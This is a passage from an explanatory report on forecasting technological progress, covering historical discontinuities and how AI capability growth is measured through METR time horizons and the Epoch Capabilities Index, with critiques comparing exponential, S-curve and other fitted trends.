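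They acknowledge that this success was partly built in, because the measure resembles the rule used to create the planted patent. They got more convincing results from more than 30,000 real patents on magnetic storage, where the three main patents behind the new read head ranked second, fifth and eleventh. The simulation contains no performance data, so it cannot show whether jumps in performance are real. The argument about sparse data rests instead on historical records.

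AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) found jumps in such records. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then gained 200 in five years, it made 100 years' progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump robust if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

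| | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years | Robust jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 robust jumps of at least a century. The researchers chose trends they suspected of containing jumps, so they regard these frequencies as a loose upper bound. A second survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and includes a guess that about four would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard.

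Park and Magee's claim is therefore too sweeping. Conventional explosives became about four times as powerful per unit of weight over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful by the same measure as the best conventional explosives, a jump that gaps in the data could not explain. But the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look larger in slow-moving fields. A fivefold gain is four years of progress for a technology that improves at 40% a year and 161 years for one that improves at 1%.

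The groups also measured different things. Magee's group uses ratios of performance to cost, weight or another constraint. In AI Impacts' survey, 73 of the 88 jumps were in single features of products, such as ship size, though these features made up only 16 of the 38 trends. A jump in one feature does not make a technology dominant. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives per unit of energy.

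The survey also casts doubt on the crossover formula's assumption that growth rates are constant. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should recalculate the crossover with a new growth rate as well as a smaller gap.

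### Why displacement looks sudden

An entrant can take over a market quickly even if neither technology improves suddenly. Suppose each buyer switches when the entrant's performance per dollar reaches some multiple of the incumbent's, from 0.8 for the most eager buyers to 2 for the most reluctant. In the example where the entrant improves at 40% a year and the incumbent at 5%, the entrant sells nothing for 5.9 years and then takes the whole market in the next 2.6. If the entrant improves at only 10%, its first sale comes after 42 years and the switch takes another 18. The entrant improves steadily in both cases, but its sales alone would look like a long failure followed by a sudden success.

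If buyers differ much more than this, the incumbent survives long after the crossover. Grace reports that people seem to have kept using other ginning methods for at least sixty years after Eli Whitney invented his cotton gin in 1793, despite its reputation as a revolutionary invention.

Aircraft overtook ocean liners late and suddenly. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so aeroplanes matched liners on speed from the start. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aircraft kept getting faster while their range was still too short for the crossing, so the record jumped when two pilots managed it in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Even then, the pilots were flying a modified bomber to win a newspaper's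 prize, and liners carried most transatlantic passengers for decades afterwards.

Missiles overtook aircraft in the same way. In 1957 the first intercontinental ballistic missile cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already going thousands of miles per hour. Grace points out that an observer could have predicted the jump by noticing that rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft and working out how fast a rocket had to go to cross the Atlantic.

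## How AI capability is measured over time

Forecasting when AI will overtake its rivals requires a rate of improvement. Aircraft progress can be measured in speed and range, but most AI tests give only a percentage of correct answers. The two main measures that remain useful for longer than any single test are the time horizon, from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

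### Why percentage scores flatten

Developers usually compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. For several years a common benchmark for language models was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Random guessing gives 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating.

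A score that can only rise from 25% to 93% can double less than twice, so it cannot grow exponentially for long, however the technology changes. The gain of 3.8 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 gives little idea of how much the models improved. GPT-4.1 still answered 9.8% of the questions incorrectly, and most of those errors may be due to flaws in the test.

When scores cluster near the maximum, researchers write a harder test. On Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, the best score more than tripled, from 13.4% to 44.7% by April 2026, but it can double only once more because it cannot exceed 100%. Each new test also has its own scale. Nobody knows how many points on MMLU equal one point on Humanity's Last Exam, so combining scores from successive benchmarks does not give a long-run rate of progress.

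### Timing people and testing machines

METR avoids the ceiling on benchmark scores by measuring tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The method depends on human time being a good guide to difficulty for AI, and METR found that it was. Models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people a few minutes, and succeeded much less often on longer ones.

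The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, nearly all related to software. The shortest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a programmer a few seconds. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips takes about eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30. Each task consists of written instructions and a program that scores the answer.

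METR pays software engineers to attempt the tasks and times them, usually for about four attempts per task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), describes how METR turns these times into one value per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, it could not get valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

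An AI system then receives the same instructions and attempts each task several times without help. METR records only success or failure. It ignores how long the AI takes, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for 12 hours. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the system's general ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

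The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Fitting one of these curves to those two points gives a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

| Human time for the task | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
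|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 69% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

The curve is shallow, so the model fails at many tasks much shorter than its horizon and completes some that are much longer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main problem with these systems. On the same curve, the 95% horizon is about two minutes and the 99% horizon about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations and could be badly wrong, since a few faulty scoring programs would spoil a measurement at 99%. But a five-hour horizon clearly does not mean the model can replace a programmer for five hours.

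The threshold matters less for the growth rate. If β is the same for every system, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double in the same time. METR's original method instead fits a separate β to each system. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 the longest 50% horizon on record, but an 80% horizon about the same as those of older models. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared β predicts results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures, which confirms earlier work for METR. Some of the unusual gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons may therefore come from noise in the β fitted to it.

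### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table gives Lee's figures for METR's 50% horizon, except the last row, which comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
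| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

The horizons of the leading models lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis against release date. METR uses these dates only to place the points on the chart, so the straight line is not built into the method. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express that the organisation "definitely" had not expected such a clear trend.

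METR has published several doubling times, starting with about seven months in its first paper. It recalculated the trend in January 2026, when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026).

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 (first paper) | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

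The periods overlap, and the shortest includes the fewest models and the least certain horizons. For example, between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. The doubling time would be 4.8 months if the true horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and 2.1 months if it was 66 hours.

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model, lowering the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. This is probably why METR's Joel Becker, whom Lee interviewed, remembered about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while METR's website gave 12. A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The correction therefore affects a single model's horizon much more than the trend since 2019.

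### How far to trust the horizons

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the test suite contains tasks the model usually fails. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by February METR (2026) was already calling the larger suite "nearly saturated". Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours.

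When a benchmark saturates, percentage scores bunch together, while METR's confidence intervals widen, mainly at the top. The results still show that Claude Mythos Preview can do longer tasks than GPT-5, but not how much longer. METR said that 16 hours was the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and in June 2026 it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. METR also does not test every model, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page for new measurements, warns that it may skip some releases for lack of capacity.

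Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler points out that METR treats each human time as exact, although it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. Accounting for that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. People who give up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished, so averaging only the successes underestimates how long the task takes. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

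In every version of this analysis, however, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic chart moves up or down but its slope stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises one such possibility that he could not test, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers. Suppose that typical programmers would need 16 hours for tasks that METR's stronger ones finished in 8, while the four-minute tasks are timed correctly. The measured climb from 4 minutes to 8 hours is 6.9 doublings, but the true climb, to 16 hours, would be 7.9, so the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than the published one.

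This weakens part of Nathan Witkin's critique, *Against the METR graph*, which argues that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. A sample of unusually fast programmers would make the horizons too short, but it would not change the growth rate unless the bias varied with task length.

Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks differ from real ones, which more timing data would not fix. He cites METR's own list of differences. A program has to be able to score every answer, which rules out many open-ended tasks. The AI never has to coordinate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to use a limited resource carefully, and few of the tasks penalize mistakes. A time horizon therefore measures ability at self-contained software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of real research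 tasks of two to four hours in October 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers more subjects than METR's suite because it reuses benchmarks that other people have written. Its statistical model comes from item-response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different tests. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

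where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Suppose that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 4, with a = 1 for both.

| Capability of the model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
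| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Capability rises by 2 at each step, but progress seems to stop after the second model if we look only at the easy benchmark, and to start there if we look only at the hard one. Epoch AI works backwards from the scores of many models on many benchmarks to find the values of C, D and a that fit them best. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks. New benchmarks can be added as old ones saturate, so the index has no fixed ceiling.

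A point on Epoch AI's index, like a point of Elo, has no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR measures ability by how long tasks take humans, whereas Epoch AI gives up that link to human time so that it can combine many benchmarks.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index, o1 scored 142.3, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the index has followed a roughly linear trend for two years. Marcus points out that Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon caused alarm in May 2026, was not far off this trend.

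Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar index. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to a METR investigation described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

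### The same progress in points and in hours

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that converts the straight line of the index into the exponential of time horizons. Among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If a model with an index score of E₀ has a horizon of h₀, a model with a score of E has a horizon of

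h = h₀·2^((E − E₀)/5)

If the score rises by a constant number of points each year, the horizon then grows by a constant factor each year. At r points a year, the horizon doubles every 60/r months, so at 15 points a year it doubles every four months. The table starts from a hypothetical model with a score of 150 and an 80% horizon of half an hour.

| Year | Index | Increase in points | 80% horizon | Increase in hours |
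|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | | 30 minutes | |
| 1 | 165 | 15 | 4 hours | 3.5 |
| 2 | 180 | 15 | 32 hours | 28 |
| 3 | 195 | 15 | 256 hours | 224 |

The index and the scale in hours describe the same progress, so the steeper curve in hours is not evidence that progress is speeding up. If progress were speeding up, the index would gain more points each year and the number of hours would double in less time.

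The rule is approximate. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4, which by the rule makes its horizon about 29 times as long. METR measured a 45-fold increase in the 50% horizon, from 4 minutes to 3 hours. Some of the difference may come from comparing horizons at different success rates.

The two measures also differ somewhat on recent progress. At 14 or 15 points a year, the rule gives a doubling time of four months or slightly more. METR's doubling time of 89 days for models released from 2024 would correspond to about 20 points a year. AI may have improved faster at software tasks than across the mixture of subjects in Epoch AI's benchmarks, or the uncertain time horizons of the latest models may be overestimates. Neither measure can show which explanation is right.

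Some forecasters use the rule to estimate horizons that METR cannot measure. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30–40 hours. The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take about 30 hours, so METR cannot use them to confirm or refute this estimate. Naam rejects such estimates because, in real research at OpenAI and Google, AI reliably completes only far shorter tasks.

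### Whether every doubling is equally hard

The rule of thumb and METR's own curve both assume that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), the same for every system, which could rise at any rate but never fall:

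ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Over most of the range, f is close to the straight line that METR's assumption implies, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 3 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

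An invented example shows how this distorts a trend. Suppose that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.2. Suppose also that a system's ability grows steadily by one unit every six months. Its horizon would take four months to rise from 3 to 30 minutes, but 20 months to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's chart, progress would seem to slow sharply at 30 minutes, even though the system kept improving at the same rate.

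Their second, more elaborate model gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long it takes humans, partly on which of 79 families of similar tasks it belongs to, and partly on the task itself. The model also accounts for repeated attempts at a task not being independent. If they were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases, but in METR's data they did in 83%. Ten attempts at one task therefore give much less information than single attempts at ten different tasks.

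Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by repeatedly setting aside about a fifth of the task families, fitting each model to the rest, and scoring its predictions for the tasks set aside. Both of their models beat the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. Several of those horizons moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The three models give nearly the same curve for the strongest systems, so the correction hardly affects the latest horizons.

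Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, which they call "entirely empirical". They question only what an equal step on the chart means. One of their results helps explain why the trend is so straight. When they rescaled the abilities (α) from their second model and plotted them on METR's chart, the points matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (r² = 0.996). Their own corrected horizons matched them less well. METR's straight-line formula may therefore be measuring general ability at software tasks and expressing it in minutes, which would make its chart more like the ECI than it appears.

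### Two checks on a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two diagnostic plots alongside any time horizon, both of which test whether human time is a good scale for AI ability. They divide this question into predictiveness, or whether longer tasks are harder for AI, and comparability, or whether multiplying human time by a given factor always increases difficulty by the same amount.

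The first plot shows each task as a point, with human time on the horizontal axis and estimated difficulty for AI on the vertical axis. Human time predicts difficulty well if the points rise steeply compared with their scatter, but not if they form a flat cloud. For METR's tasks, human time predicts difficulty well over the full range, but not among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

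The second plot shows how the estimated chance of success rises from one AI release to the next, with a line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Wide gaps between the lines mean that the time a task takes humans separates easy tasks from hard ones. On METR's data, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly touch. A system with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task, although the horizons alone would suggest that ability had nearly quadrupled.

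Outside software, the time a task takes humans may not even predict how well AI will do on it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found little relationship between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little in such a field, because a system that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks may do no better on ten-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian also suggest that human time may not be the best scale for robots.

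### Tasks longer than a day

The same problem could return when METR adds longer tasks, because nobody knows the shape of f beyond about 30 hours. If f is flat between two days and two weeks, for example, a small improvement in ability would make the horizon jump from one to the other, and the chart would show a sharp acceleration. If f is steep there, the horizon would almost stop growing while the models kept improving at their usual rate. Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks based on a straight-line model would not detect either case, but their plots would.

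Timing programmers on long tasks is also expensive. METR pays them at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost nearly $1 million, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

METR published its first results with longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

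The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Progress on the original suite, where a program scores every answer, may therefore overstate progress on tasks that require judgement.

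## Which curve fits the AI data

METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, as they would if growth were exponential, with an r² of 0.98 in METR's first paper. But an S-curve also looks exponential early on, and so can a curve whose growth rate rises slowly. Forecasters have fitted all three to much the same data, and AI companies have since released models whose results can be used to test some of these curves.

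### An S-curve through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as an exponential. They used the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted a logistic curve:

h(d) = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

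Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. METR had also tried an S-curve and placed its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

They offered the curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in its abstract they still say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

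The S-curve fit the measured horizons much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of the numbers implies, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

The comparison is unfair because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which minimizes proportional errors, whereas Ge and colleagues minimized errors in minutes. Suppose a curve puts GPT-2 at 20 seconds, when METR measured 2 seconds, and GPT-5 at 110 minutes, when METR measured about 138 minutes on its task suite at the time. The GPT-2 error is proportionally larger, a factor of 10 compared with about 1.25, but the GPT-5 error is larger in minutes, about 28 compared with 0.3.

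| Mistake | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds instead of 2 | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| 110 minutes instead of 138 | 784 | 0.05 |

The error for GPT-5 counts nearly 9,000 times as much as the error for GPT-2 when both are measured in minutes, but the error for GPT-2 counts about 100 times as much when they are measured in logarithms. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the models with the longest horizons. Only five of the 15 models came out in 2025, and a curve with three adjustable parameters can easily pass close to five points. METR's line has two parameters and is fitted to all 15 models, with equal proportional errors counting equally.

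The S-curve was certain to have the smaller error in minutes. An S-curve with a high enough ceiling is practically identical to an exponential, so the best S-curve can never do worse than an exponential on the measure used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also tested each curve on the same data they had fitted it to, so the errors don't measure how well the curves forecast.

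### Multiplying two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also explain why they expect a plateau. They divide a model's ability into two parts. Base ability comes mainly from larger models and more training data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. They multiply the two parts, because reasoning makes a strong base model more useful but cannot replace one:

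h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

In one fitted model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and reasoning ability counts only for reasoning models. The fit places the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024 and projects the one for reasoning ability for 6 June 2026. On this account, progress seemed exponential because reasoning began to improve rapidly just as base ability levelled off.

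They support the argument with a theorem about a product of k S-curves whose inflection points are spaced α apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα)

Well before the first inflection point, each of the k factors grows exponentially at rate 1, so their product f grows like e^(kx). Each time x passes an inflection point, one factor stops growing and the product's growth rate falls by about 1. With three factors, the rate is 3 at first, then 2, then 1, then close to zero. After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1.

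This theorem gives a plateau because it assumes there are only k S-curves. Its curve also differs somewhat from the one Ge and colleagues fitted. In the theorem, the growth rate can only fall, but METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024. The fitted formula allows for this because of the "1 +" in the brackets. The bracket stays near 1 while r is close to zero, so reasoning adds almost no growth until r rises.

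Ge and colleagues fitted the formula with S-curves, with exponentials and with flexible curves called splines. The mean squared errors were 204 for the S-curves, 512 for the splines and 2,875 for the exponentials, which they took as a sign that S-curves are more plausible within their model. But these errors are poor evidence about the shape of growth, because the parameters were chosen to predict success on individual tasks, not to minimize errors in minutes. The formula with exponentials could have had a much lower error, since with a tiny γ₂ it can imitate METR's single exponential, which had an error of 340.

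Their forecast depends on whether researchers will make another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave that question to others. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates the main discoveries behind today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design that nearly all language models use) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. The gaps shrink from decades to two years. If breakthroughs keep arriving this often, successive S-curves could sustain exponential growth, as successive battery types did for energy storage. The list probably exaggerates the trend, because recent advances tend to seem more important than they will in twenty years.

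### How the S-curve did on later models

Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling of their single S-curve, but their results imply that it is below 316 minutes, or 5.3 hours. The curve's mean squared error of 27 over 15 models means that it was within about 20 minutes of every model's measured value, so it was at most 158 minutes when GPT-5 came out. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which was two months earlier, so half the ceiling must be less than 158 minutes.

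| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–20.4 hours | old |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | new |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | new |

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the paper's data, and METR had measured its time horizon before the paper appeared. That horizon, 4.8 hours, was already close to the highest ceiling the S-curve could have had. Claude Opus 4.6 came out later with a horizon more than twice that ceiling.

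METR measured the two later models on a new suite of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which generally gave recent models longer horizons. METR reports that it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same 55% gives 8.2 hours, which is inside the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 but just below the one for Claude Mythos Preview. The later models are therefore strong evidence against a plateau at the level of this S-curve, but they do not rule out a higher one. A new S-curve fitted to the longer series might again have an inflection point close to the present, since S-curve forecasts tend to have that bias.

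The product of two S-curves is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only after that. METR's original trend gives about five hours for July 2026, so this model also underestimated Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. If progress had then levelled off as forecast, METR's November 2026 update should have shown signs of a plateau, but Newsroom America mentions only continued exponential growth and weaker results on judgement.

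### How METR's exponential did

METR's original exponential also failed on the later models, because they improved faster than it predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes when it came out in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. The table extends that 60-minute horizon over the 346 days at three rates.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
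| 207 days (close to METR's first estimate) | 3.2 hours |
| 131 days (METR's trend from 2023) | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days (METR's trend from 2024) | 14.8 hours |

METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times the prediction from its first estimate. Even 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, would mean the horizon had doubled every 144 days. The two faster rates give predictions closer to the measurement, but they are not independent forecasts because METR calculated them in January 2026 from data that included most of the same year. METR mentioned in its first paper that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this.

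Both horizons come from the new task suite, so the change of suite cannot explain the failure in this case, but it does affect the trend over longer periods. On the new suite, METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This change alone multiplied the measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by at least 2.4, which is more than one doubling.

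The 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. METR's first estimates of it were about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 63 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. A 207-day doubling time predicts 48 minutes for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was released. The two estimates imply a doubling every 5.5 months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every 3.2 months. Readers of the blog post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two horizons had previously always grown together, and suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons. Some of the noise could also be in the 80% horizons, which depend on how steeply METR's fitted curve falls for each model.

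The raw results suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 was a large improvement. The suite had 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the post and works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent pace continued. A month later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours.

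Another exponential forecast proved too low even sooner. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the time horizons of models that have to answer immediately, without working through the problem in writing. An exponential fitted these horizons slightly better than a hyperbola (r² of 0.87 against 0.82) and much better than a straight line (0.46). The researchers also preferred it because the date at which the hyperbola reached infinity varied widely when they resampled the data. Using models up to April 2026, they forecast a horizon of about 7 minutes in 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's September 2026 model probably has a horizon of 15–40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

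### Four curves that fit equally well

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) compared four curves for the growth of AI ability, using METR's task results: a straight line, a quadratic (which steepens), a power law (which can steepen or flatten), and a curve with a ceiling. Moss used item-response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Under that assumption, a straight-line rise in ability produces exponential growth in time horizons.

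All four fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The table gives the dates when each predicts the 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals. Moss chose 125 years because people who believe the AI Futures Project's forecasts might associate that horizon with fully automated programming.

| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
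| Straight line (exponential horizons) | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| With a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach the first threshold ten months apart and the second two and a half years apart. The intervals understate the uncertainty because Moss treats the human times as exact. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

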